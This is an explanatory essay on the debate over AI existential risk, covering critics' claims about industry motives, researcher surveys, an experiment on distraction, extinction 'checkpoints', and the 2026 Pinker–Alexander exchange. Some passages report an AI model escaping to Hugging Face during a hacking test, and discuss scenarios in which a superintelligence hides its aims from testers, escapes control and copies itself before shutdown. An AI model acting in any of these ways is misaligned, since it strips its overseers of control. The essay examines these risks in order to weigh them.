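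There is also little evidence that fear brings in money. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked for some and found none. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

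In his resignation post, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Jacob Coxon writes that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", although he hears the same people express fear. If he is right about what he heard, these executives understate their fear in public, unlike advertisers, who usually exaggerate.

Several critics don't think the worried people are lying. Richards and colleagues wrote that most of the alarmed researchers probably have real concerns. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, treats their sincerity as the problem. He argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, but that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning the race to build one will care less about the damage they do along the way.

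His example is the OpenAI model that escaped to Hugging Face. OpenAI had removed restrictions from its agents because, he says, it was desperate to make progress on a hacking test. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping one will win a navigation challenge before it crashes. He allows that OpenAI's interest in selling shares to the public may have added pressure, but his sources have persuaded him that futurist ideas matter more.

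Newport therefore thinks the companies act on their beliefs, whereas the sales theory is that they profess those beliefs because doing so serves their commercial interests. In reply to his separate claim that superintelligence is many innovations away, one reader said that the best models scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, early in 2026 and had solved it by September. That shows how quickly models can gain an ability they lacked, though not that superintelligence is close.

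### Researchers with nothing to sell

Alexander also points to people who have no AI products to sell. He cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most, he says, were academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and 72% said AI safety research should have a higher priority.

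Grace has run the survey four times since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so one can compare the results. In 2023, 1,321 people answered a question about the same outcome. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. If over half gave at least 10% a year later, the median at least doubled.

But "over half" is best read as the result for one wording of the question. The 2023 survey asked about extinction in several ways, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the 38% figure comes from a question about "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as an example. That question also told respondents to assume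 that AI could outperform people at every task. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the survey's questions.

Even the lowest of these figures is hard to reconcile with the idea that only people selling AI are afraid of it. It doesn't quite establish Alexander's claim that outsiders are as concerned as company staff, which would require a separate figure for staff. Academics also have their own interests, since grants are easier to win in a field that everyone considers important. But *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a newer survey in November, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, a position that is hard to explain as an attempt to promote a product.

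Some people have also risked money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander writes that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but this is true of Hinton only after he left Google. Alexander also notes that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

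### Who counts as an expert?

Even a sincere and independent AI researcher may not be an authority on extinction. Ball reports that Hinton told the BBC programme *Newsnight* in September that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". The presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Ball complains that journalists assume the people who make the technology must know best.

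Bender has a point, because the argument for existential risk crosses several fields, and Hinton's work on neural networks doesn't qualify him to judge all of it. Whether training can give a system goals that nobody chose is a question about machine learning. But biologists are better placed to judge whether an engineered disease could kill everyone, and political scientists know more about whether governments would react in time.

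The same standard applies to the critics, since working outside the industry doesn't make a linguist or a science writer an authority on extinction either. Hinton and Bengio are well placed to judge what training does to a system, which is one of the most disputed steps in the argument.

### Rules that suit the companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry makes the rules that should restrain it work in its favor. Alexander says this is the most popular of the three stories. If AI could kill everyone, governments might trust only a few large, well-connected companies with it and ban everyone else from building it.

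O'Sullivan has a different idea of what the companies want. He says the role of humanity's guardian requires "minimal regulation", not a strict licensing system. A company might want light rules for itself and heavy ones for its rivals, but a critic who says so should point to a rule that would have this effect. Richards and colleagues gave a possible example. Limits on publicly releasing AI models and training data make sense if the fear is a runaway system, but they could also make monopolies harder to prevent.

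Other proposals would mostly burden the largest companies. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk that applied to the largest models. He said it could burden the state's AI companies and that it overlooked smaller models. Swoboda and colleagues cite the veto as evidence that fear of extinction doesn't dictate what politicians do. They add that executives usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy executives did. An executive who frightens lawmakers may get stricter rules than he wanted, which is one reason to agree with Alexander that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

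But regulatory capture doesn't require a plot. Laws against selling alcohol on Sundays pleased Baptists, who sincerely thought drinking was sinful, and bootleggers, who gained a day without legal competition. Similarly, a sincere warning about AI could lead to rules that favour large companies. Whether a proposed rule would do so depends on who could afford to comply with it.

### Industry money and the backlash

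Financial interests may also help explain the attacks on people who warn about AI. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) claims that people and political groups close to the AI industry did much to produce and spread the criticism that followed Coxon's resignation. Using AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts and identified dozens of accounts promoting this criticism. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" and arguing that existing liability laws could replace regulation. Each line of attack spiked immediately after the resignation.

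The accounts he found have ties to the White House, to industry-affiliated advocacy groups such as Leading The Future, and to Marc Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of the political advocacy. Around the same time, President Donald Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

Johnston's evidence supports the claims that people with money at stake joined the backlash and that industry pays for some of the lobbying behind it. It is weaker evidence that anyone paid for or coordinated the posts, because unpaid critics would also post more after a big news story. He selected accounts that were promoting the attacks, so we can't tell from his collection what share of all critics have industry ties. He names several frequent posters with no known ties, including one on the left, and accepts that many well-funded groups also promote warnings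 about AI.

The industry is divided as well. Johnston writes that Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have all endorsed developing ways to pace frontier AI development, while other parts of the industry campaign against regulation. Anyone who says the industry wants people to be afraid has to specify which part.

### Do extinction stories distract people?

The distraction claim doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Ball cites the science-policy expert Jack Stilgoe, who thinks claims about extinction may obscure real dangers whether or not anyone intends it. Ball's own examples of such dangers are fraud, AI-generated child sexual abuse images, copyright violations, and deepfakes that subvert democracy.

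*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* to keep differences in writing style from affecting the results.

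Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. If extinction stories distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they were testing 69 hypotheses. Even if all 69 were false, about three or four would pass an unadjusted test by chance.

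| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
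| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment favours the distraction claim. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment, where participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

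These results are about what individuals said after reading five headlines. Participants could rate every danger as serious, whereas a parliament has to choose which bills to debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that the experiments count against a simple effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

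### Do they distract governments?

Richards and colleagues argue that governments pass a limited number of laws each year and researchers can't study every danger at once. They note that an asteroid could also cause human extinction, yet people spend relatively little on preventing an impact because the probability is low.

O'Sullivan thinks the diversion has already happened. He notes that President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned labour and discrimination but placed its strongest duties on the developers of very large models, and that Britain set up a taskforce centred on extreme risks. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the same order also addressed bias, fraud and job losses, and that Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in the same month that he vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. They also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics and funding for organisations that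 work on it had grown or held steady.

Steady interest in immediate harms is weaker evidence against the distraction argument than it looks. ChatGPT gave people new reasons to worry about these harms too, and concern might have grown faster if nobody had talked about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased and toxic text from training data may help with present harms but do little to prevent extinction. They find the distraction argument largely unsupported, which is fair, although a modest effect on institutions remains possible.

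Even a large effect wouldn't show that the fear is mistaken. If the danger is real, it deserves some of the attention that would otherwise go to other problems, and how much depends partly on how soon it might arrive. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* argued for dealing with urgent harms first because superintelligence seemed remote. It said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even at the level of a human technician. By October 2026, the TasteVal study had found a model that used computing time more efficiently than human experts when choosing research experiments.

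Ball makes a better point about responsibility. News reports said that the model in the Hugging Face incident had "gone rogue", as if nobody had built it or decided how to test it. He quotes the linguist Brigitte Nerlich, who complained that a report commissioned by OpenAI described the agents' "workstreams" without treating the company as the investigator in charge. This criticism holds even if the fear of AI is justified, because a company can be responsible for what its model does and the model can still be dangerous.

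### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

If human decisions made the Hugging Face incident possible, people might also be able to prevent something much worse. Richards and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence may arrive, and ask how it could kill everyone. They say that one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing its environment. They argue that none of these applies to AI today, because people supply its electricity and chips, it can't physically hunt anyone, and people decide how many data centres to build.

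Richards and colleagues consider extinction very unlikely, though not impossible. They argue that a superintelligence could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and that each major step towards one would be a "natural checkpoint" where people could intervene, as would giving an AI control of weapons of mass destruction. They want some research on extinction risk to continue and object only to making it a global priority.

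One of their examples supports their opponents' argument. They cite the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period to show that a less intelligent species can wipe out a more intelligent one. The plants changed the atmosphere, which probably contributed to the loss of three-quarters of all species. Any harm they did was a side effect of growing, just as the harm done by Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is a side effect of making paperclips.

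Swoboda and colleagues divide the argument's checkpoints into those before a superintelligence exists and those after. They think the later ones are unlikely to work, because a system that surpassed people at planning, persuasion and hacking could make money on financial markets, break into military networks, and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. But this reasoning relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. A system could greatly exceed human cognitive performance without succeeding at every task, and being able to hack a network doesn't mean being able to build a chip factory. Their reply shows only that the later checkpoints might fail.

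Their case about the earlier checkpoint is stronger because it draws on what developers have done. They quote Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent doomsday computer, "don't build one". To follow it, developers would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and all of them would have to stop. New models have shown abilities nobody predicted. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined. Amodei, Altman and Musk have since endorsed pacing, but their endorsement is not a binding agreement among competitors.

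Many people who fear AI would accept the argument's conclusion that humanity can still prevent the catastrophe. They are asking people to use the checkpoints, so the existence of checkpoints is a reason to dismiss their warning only if people would use them without it.

Swoboda and colleagues also assess what they call the Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings such as recklessness, ignorance or malice, and society already has good reasons to reduce those failings, so there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeovers.

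They reply that someone may have to study takeovers to learn which failings matter most. They also doubt that every danger requires a failing, because researchers working separately could each do something blameless that becomes dangerous in combination. If a defender calls the combination careless, and counts every technological disaster as human failing, the claim becomes true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide what to fix. They conclude that none of the three arguments gives a compelling reason to stop prioritising existential risk.

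### Witnesses and arguments

Writers on both sides have connections that a suspicious reader could hold against them. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the philosophical paper, works for the Future of Life Institute. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the checkpoints essay, is a vice president at Google, and Brookings discloses that Meta is a donor. These connections matter more when the reader has to take the writer's word for a claim.

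Suppose a roofer who would profit from the repair tells a homeowner that her roof is about to collapse. If he would say the same about any roof, his warning is no reason for her to worry more, but it is also no reason to conclude that the roof is sound. If he takes her to the attic and shows her a rotten beam, his motive no longer matters, because she can test the wood herself or ask another roofer to look.

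Outsiders can't retrace how Hubinger reached his 10% estimate, so it is reasonable to ask about his interests. Anyone can check Bostrom's argument that a machine can't complete its task after someone switches it off, so a critic has to find the flaw in it no matter who profits from it. Evidence from inside AI companies falls in between. When Anthropic audits its own model, the public has to trust the company's account of what it found, so its commercial interests are a good reason to demand that outsiders be able to repeat the tests.

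## What came of the 2026 exchange between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander?

In September 2026 Scott Alexander asked Steven Pinker, one of the best-known critics of the fear of AI, to answer for how he treated his opponents. An outsider can ask this of someone even though checking his arguments doesn't require trusting him. Their quarrel went back to a book Pinker had published eight years earlier.

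### Pinker's 2018 chapter

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker used long-run statistics to argue that human life has been getting longer, safer and richer. One chapter answers the objection that a catastrophe could undo all this progress. Pinker called nuclear war and climate change serious challenges, but he made fun of what he called the "Robopocalypse". Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, an adapted extract, contains four arguments about AI:

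1. Being intelligent is not the same as wanting something, so a machine that people design need not have the urge to dominate that evolution gave human beings.
2. Intelligence is not a "miraculous elixir" that solves every problem, because any thinker has to learn about the world one domain at a time.
3. A superintelligent machine could do little without human cooperation, since it would need factories, materials and energy to build better chips for itself.
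4. Stories about a machine that follows an instruction too literally are "self-refuting", because they require brilliant designers who don't test their machine and a brilliant machine that can't understand what people mean.

Pinker defended the first two against Scott Aaronson in 2022. His fourth argument concerns cases like a machine that floods a town because it was told only to maintain the water level behind a dam. He wrote that balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence, not extras that engineers might forget to install.

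Pinker has turned out to be largely right about understanding. Language models usually grasp what a person means by a loosely worded request. But a machine can understand what people want without sharing those goals, just as a swindler knows that his victim would like to keep her savings. Pinker's first argument separates intelligence from goals, so he can't rely on a machine's intelligence to give it the right ones. He also expected developers to test a system before giving it power. They do run tests, but the OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face escaped during one.

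Pinker also warns in the chapter that predictions of doom can do harm. He blamed the nuclear arms race of the 1960s on fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist, and noted that fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons was used to justify the 2003 invasion. He worried most about fatalism. He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most of those who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. The survey doesn't show that warnings made anyone selfish, since gloomy people may be more likely to agree with both statements.

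Pinker added that people have a limited supply of money and worry. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, a March 2018 blog post, accepted this but objected that the argument assumes what is in dispute, because how much money and worry AI deserves depends on whether the risk is serious.

### Torres's critique

Émile Torres (then publishing as Phil Torres), who had answered Michael Shermer in 2017, went through part of the chapter almost sentence by sentence in *A detailed critique of one section*. Torres thought Pinker's overall contribution to culture was positive, but accused him of attacking "a small village of straw men", weak positions that his serious opponents do not hold.

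Torres argued that one of Pinker's straw men was the pessimist, because Pinker had framed the debate as optimists against pessimists. Many people who study extinction, including Bostrom, hope that technology will give their descendants wonderful lives, and they fear a catastrophe partly because it would prevent this. Torres also objected that Pinker mentioned only the false alarms. People who warned about Hitler in the 1930s were right, and warnings about the ozone layer led to the 1987 treaty that protected it.

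Torres (2019) asked several people Pinker had cited what they thought of his use of their work, and reported their answers in the Salon article *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*. Pinker defended himself in an email, which Why Evolution Is True reproduced in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019).

The most serious complaint was that Pinker had listed Stuart Russell among the experts who publicly doubted that AI posed an existential threat, although Russell had co-written a 2016 article whose title began "Yes, We Are Worried". Russell told Torres that the description was incorrect. Pinker replied that Russell had also written "there are reasons for optimism" and had named five ways of managing the risks, which suggested to him that the fears were ill-conceived. This is a poor defence, because someone can be optimistic about managing a risk and still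 believe that it is real.

Pinker had a better answer about the writer Eric Zencey, whom he had quoted as saying that there is "seduction in apocalyptic thinking" because it gives a person's life historical meaning. Zencey told Torres that the quotation was accurate but "taken completely out of context", since he did expect an ecological disaster. Pinker answered that he had quoted an observation about psychology, which Zencey still accepted, and had not claimed that Zencey thought the fears were groundless. He also quoted Zencey's remark to him that the seductiveness of such thinking "doesn't make it wrong", and agreed with it. That remark would have helped readers of the chapter, because it separates the appeal of a belief from its truth.

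Pinker was less convincing about Kai Bird, who had written in a book review that the "grim facts" about nuclear weapons should persuade any reasonable person that "humanity is screwed". Pinker had used the line to illustrate fatalism about threats in general, but Bird told Torres he had not meant that Armageddon was inevitable. Pinker said that the line was only an irreverent transition and that he had not claimed Bird agreed with him.

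Torres also caught a factual error. Pinker had written that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad human-level abilities. Torres wrote that there were at least 45, including one at Harvard, where Pinker teaches.

Neither Torres nor Pinker kept to the evidence. Torres ended the Salon article by inviting readers to look for more errors, "perhaps intentionally concealed". Pinker wrote that Torres was trying to make a career out of warning about AI, and that his own book therefore posed "an existential threat to Phil Torres's career". That remark is relevant to what Pinker said in 2026 about attacking ideas rather than people.

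### A challenge and three letters

On 20 September 2026, twelve days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Alexander wrote to Pinker on X, "I think you've done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous." He offered to debate Pinker publicly, anywhere and at any time. Pinker later described this as an offer of a debate with money at stake.

Pinker declined six days later in an open letter in Quillette. He compared the challenge to a duel and said he would fire his pistol into the ground. In his view, a debate with an audience vote forces a complicated subject into two sides and rewards clever put-downs, and its result depends on who happens to be in the audience. He had taken part in only one such debate, and although his side won, he did not find it edifying. He suggested that if Alexander liked bets, they should bet on verifiable predictions.

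Pinker apologised for any unintended offence. He called Alexander brilliant and his integrity inspiring, and said they agreed on almost everything. But he repeated that most doom scenarios were preposterous, and he asked Alexander not to confuse an attack on an idea with an attack on a person.

Alexander replied on 6 October. He conceded that live debates are bad for finding the truth but said that finding it had not been his purpose. He joked that he had proposed a debate because California law forbids duels. He considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and wanted to read it back to him on a stage, asking "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence. He promised to answer the four arguments in Pinker's letter and then attack Pinker's honour. The first was the argument about intelligence and omniscience that Pinker had made in the book and again to Aaronson.

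On 23 November Pinker published a much longer reply, also in Quillette. He applied Alexander's question to the doomsday forecasts, beginning with *AI 2027*. According to 网易's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (2026), a condensed translation on the Chinese web portal NetEase, he wrote that he thought the questions important enough to discuss seriously and that he did not want a public trial or a personal feud. Four days later he discussed them on a podcast with Shermer, a fellow sceptic, although Alexander had asked him to face someone who would push back.

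### Did Pinker attack people or ideas?

Alexander made his main accusation in a second post on 20 September, writing that Pinker's chief contributions to the public discussion had been "to say, or to boost other people saying" a series of insulting things about people who fear AI. Pinker, puzzled, wrote that he had never criticised Alexander or publicly disagreed with him, let alone called him "paranoid" or a "weird moron".

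The table compares some of the accusations with the closest passages in Pinker's own writing. The first passage comes from his essay for the website Edge.org, as quoted in *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016). The third is from his 2023 comments on Marginal Revolution.

| Alexander's accusation | Nearest passage by Pinker | What Pinker was criticising |
|---|---|---|
| They fear AI only because they are male | AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence | The way people imagine machines |
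| Their beliefs are insensitive to people worried about near-term AI risks | Adding "exotic scenarios" to the list of threats dilutes the urgency of climate change and nuclear war (2018) | Priorities |
| Their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy | They share a "bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of two movements, the rationalists and effective altruists | A community's reasoning, and who belongs to it |
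| They are preposterous | Most doom scenarios are "preposterous" (2026) | The scenarios |

Most of these passages are about ideas, as Pinker maintained. Saying that people imagine robots as ambitious males doesn't imply that only males fear robots. Shermer's 2017 remark about male writers came closer to implying that. The 2023 passage is harder to classify because "bad epistemic habit" criticises how a group reasons, but the aside about membership encourages readers to distrust people because of who they associate with.

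Pinker has also been more personal than his letter suggests. In the 2018 extract he wrote that several smart people took the danger seriously "if a bit hypocritically", citing Elon Musk, whose cars use AI, and Stephen Hawking, who spoke through an "artificially intelligent synthesizer". With his remark about Torres's career, he attacked Torres's motives. And in the November reply, according to Robbins, he called concern for the suffering of machines "depraved", a word that is hard to use without implying something about the people who feel that concern.

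Pinker's denial that he had insulted Alexander is compatible with Alexander's accusation, which concerned what Pinker had said or passed on about "us", the people who fear AI. The denial is nearly accurate, but it does not answer the complaint about the group. The two men had taken opposite sides on language models in 2022, but they did so in an email discussion, which Aaronson described in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*.

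Alexander's accusation also has a weakness, because it does not distinguish what Pinker wrote from what he shared. Someone who reposts an insult helps spread it, but he may have agreed with only part of the post. Neither the 2018 extract nor the 2019 email calls anyone paranoid or mentions anyone's lifestyle, so if Pinker is responsible for those charges, it is probably because of what he shared. Alexander was also discourteous when he wrote that he would enjoy watching Pinker "squirm".

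### What they agree about

The quarrel over manners obscured how much Pinker and Alexander agreed. Both think AI can cause serious harm and support measures to make it safer. In Robbins's parody, Ayn Rand tells them they agree that the machine is dangerous, that governments should regulate it, and that nobody should ban it.

The agreement about a ban may not extend to superintelligence. Robbins also reports that Alexander sees only two acceptable futures, one in which alignment research succeeds and one with a permanent ban on minds more intelligent than people. Alexander wants limits on computing power, while Pinker's list of safeguards includes making companies liable for the harm they cause. A company can be held liable only if someone survives to sue it, so which policy makes sense depends on how likely extinction is.

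Robbins's Rand scores the exchange two and a half to one for Pinker. She gives him a point for describing intelligence as a mechanism and takes off half a point for needing fifty pages to do it. The score is a joke, and Rand's reasons include her own view that a machine can't form concepts. Her complaint that readers see "a frightened man and a calm man" but learn little about what divides them is more useful. She thinks they disagree about whether people have enough reason to control a machine.

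### Where the letters met, and where they missed

Pinker and Alexander did address each other on one part of that question. Pinker had argued since 2018 that a machine would depend on people for its chips and electricity, and by Robbins's account he still thinks this dependence protects people. Alexander answers that people will hand power over to machines. This narrows the dispute to what companies and governments will choose to automate, which observers can track year by year.

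Alexander was less accurate about what Pinker had predicted. He wrote that at each new generation of GPT, Pinker seemed to find it implausible that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. As evidence he cited Pinker's doubts in 2022 and a 2023 interview in which Pinker said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." But someone can doubt exponential improvement and still expect improvement, and in the 2018 extract Pinker wrote that AI programs "will surely get better". Pinker's actual mistake was underestimating how much better they would get.

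Pinker had long warned that false alarms could themselves lead to disaster, and events have strengthened that worry. In the long critique, Torres could not think of any notable scholar who believed that human extinction was certain within the coming decades or centuries. The most radical estimate Torres knew from a respectable scholar was the astronomer Martin Rees's even odds that civilisation would survive the century. In his November reply, as NetEase translates it, Pinker could cite the leaders of MIRI, the institute that had published a reply to Cegłowski's talk, who had put the chance of extinction above 90%. He also noted that MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted countries to be ready to bomb rogue data centres even at some risk of nuclear war. If Yudkowsky is wrong about AI, following his advice could cause the kind of disaster Pinker feared.

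The most substantial new argument in the reply concerns Alexander's estimate of the risk. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and Pinker listed six things that would all have to happen:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence that can invent weapons such as deadly microscopic machines that spread on the wind.
2. It adopts the goal, or a sub-goal, of killing everyone.
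3. It hides this from the engineers who test and monitor it, and escapes their control.
4. It obtains the physical means to kill more than eight billion people, including those on islands and in submarines.
5. It overcomes resistance from governments, armies, health services and other AI systems.
6. It carries out the whole plan perfectly in an unpredictable world.

For the total to reach 30%, Pinker calculated, each step would need a probability of about 82%:

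0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30

The arithmetic is correct, and it makes anyone who says 30% consider each step. It also helps counter the influence of vivid stories. Pinker had warned in 2018 that people judge a disaster more likely when they can easily picture it, even though adding detail to a story can only make it less probable.

But the average of 82% is less demanding than it looks, because each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. A machine that could invent such weapons and escape from its makers would find the later steps much easier. Suppose someone gives the first two steps 60% each and the other four 95% each. The total is then about 29%, and the real disagreement is about the first two steps. A critic who gave the second step only 5% could not reach a total above 5%, however likely the other steps were.

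Pinker's list also details only one route to extinction. A machine might not need windborne weapons if it could use an engineered virus, and it would not need a perfect plan if it could recover from mistakes. Each additional route raises the total chance of extinction, although nobody has shown that any of them is likely.

After the 2022 debate, a reader in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* was "surprised and saddened" that Pinker had argued about AI for years without showing familiarity with instrumental convergence. Pinker's second step now includes a sub-goal, which allows for a machine that kills people as a means to something else rather than from a lust for power. However, he still requires the machine to aim at killing them. He can fairly hold Alexander to that, since *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped to write, ends with a deliberate massacre. But Bostrom's argument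 also covers a machine that never adopts that aim and destroys what people need to live while it pursues something else.

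## When is ridicule an argument, and does it persuade?

When Pinker called most doom scenarios "preposterous", he insisted that he was attacking ideas, not people. That defence works only if ridicule can count against an idea. Writers in eighteenth-century Britain argued for decades about whether it can, after the philosopher the third Earl of Shaftesbury defended people's freedom to laugh at solemn beliefs.

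### Shaftesbury and his critics

Shaftesbury wrote *Sensus Communis* (1709) as a letter to a friend who had not expected him to praise raillery, or good-humoured mockery. He observed that people who consider a subject solemn want everyone else to treat it solemnly, yet happily mock what others hold sacred, and this made him suspicious. He wrote that "Truth, 'tis suppos'd, may bear all Lights," and counted ridicule among them.

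His reason was that false reasoning may impress people when a stern speaker delivers it but fail in easy conversation, where listeners can interrupt and ask questions. He also recommended humour as a remedy for "Superstition and melancholy Delusion", which is roughly how Cegłowski used it three centuries later.

Shaftesbury had in mind the recent case of the French Prophets, a Protestant sect active in London whose members went into fits and foretold the future. In 1707 a court sent some of them to the pillory, which, according to the reference entry *French Prophets*, seems to have made the sect more popular for a time. In a passage reproduced in The Grub Street Project's *The French Prophets*, Shaftesbury preferred the response of a puppet show at Bartholomew Fair, which was imitating their convulsions with wires and pipes. He thought fanaticism dangerous but mockery a better answer to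 it than persecution, as the London Review of Books' *Uncivil Mirth* explains.

He attached two conditions to this freedom. He was defending mockery among friends who know one another well, and he thought nobody should laugh at the public to its face. He also accepted that a joke that could not survive serious examination was "false Wit". The first condition would rule out most mockery on social media. The second is more useful here because it requires someone to check whether the joke makes a good point.

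The clergyman John Brown, in *Essays on the Characteristics* (1751), thought this checking was all that mattered. Shaftesbury had claimed that only something deformed can be ridiculous, so nobody could successfully mock real courage or honesty. Brown answered that Shaftesbury had confused being ridiculous with looking ridiculous. A true belief can look absurd if a joker hides one detail or adds another, just as a straight stick looks bent when half of it is under water. Only reasoning can reveal the trick, so ridicule can't be a test of reason.

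Brown also pointed out that everybody mocks everybody else. Drunkards and sober people, for example, laugh at each other. Every religious sect had used ridicule successfully against its rivals, and since their doctrines contradicted one another, ridicule must have helped to keep false ones alive. Scott Alexander reasoned similarly about the alternative histories that had convinced him one after another. Both arguments imply that a method that works equally well for incompatible conclusions is a poor guide to which is true.

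Shaftesbury himself suggested that Catholic priests might have done more to stop the Reformation if they had mocked Protestants instead of burning them. Brown noticed that Shaftesbury, who presented himself as a Protestant, was crediting ridicule with the power to defeat the truth.

The two also disagreed about Socrates, whom Aristophanes had mocked in *The Clouds*. Shaftesbury thought the play had only increased the philosopher's reputation. Brown quoted Plato's version of Socrates' trial speech, in which Socrates says he fears his oldest accusers most and can name only one of them, the comic playwright. Jeremiah Dyson, who defended ridicule in 1744, had argued that the play must have failed, because Socrates' enemies waited another twenty years to prosecute him. The delay makes it hard to say how much the play contributed to his death, but Plato's speech is evidence that effective ridicule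 can harm an innocent man for a long time.

Brown may have been attacking a stronger claim than Shaftesbury made. Aldridge, in *Shaftesbury and the Test of Truth* (1945), found that the phrase "ridicule, the test of truth" appears nowhere in Shaftesbury's *Characteristics*, and concluded that he had been discussing the social usefulness of ridicule. But in a passage that Liberty Fund's *Shaftesbury on the True Test of Bravery* quotes, Shaftesbury did write of "the Test of Ridicule", and said that a subject may be weighty in people's imagination and ridiculous in its own nature. He seems to have thought that laughter could reveal something about the subject itself, and Brown's objection applies to that claim too. Mockery can lead people to examine a belief they had accepted out of respect, but they still need reasons to decide whether it is true.

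### When a joke is also a refutation

Some jokes do contain a reason to reject a claim. In a *reductio ad absurdum*, a critic refutes a claim by validly deriving a false or contradictory conclusion from it. Suppose a councillor wants to ban everything that has ever killed anyone, and a colleague replies that the town hall will have to remove its stairs. The joke refutes the proposal because people have died on stairs, and even the councillor doesn't want the stairs removed.

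If the colleague had called the councillor an old woman who was afraid of her own shadow, that would have been an appeal to ridicule, which presents a claim as laughable in place of giving a reason against it. Both replies might get the same laugh. Three questions help to tell them apart:

1. Does the joke keep the premises that the other side holds?
2. Does the absurd result follow from those premises?
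3. Is the result false, or only strange?

The third question matters because true theories often have strange consequences. Einstein's theory of relativity implies that a fast-moving clock runs slow, which sounds absurd, but physicists have measured the effect.

Cegłowski jokes that Stephen Hawking, despite his brilliance, could not talk a cat into a carrier. This refutes the claim that greater intelligence always gives control over a less intelligent creature, because the claim implies that Hawking could control the cat, and he couldn't. But Bostrom's superintelligence also has technology, money and other people's help, while Hawking in the joke has only his voice. Against Bostrom, the joke therefore fails the first question, because it doesn't keep his premise.

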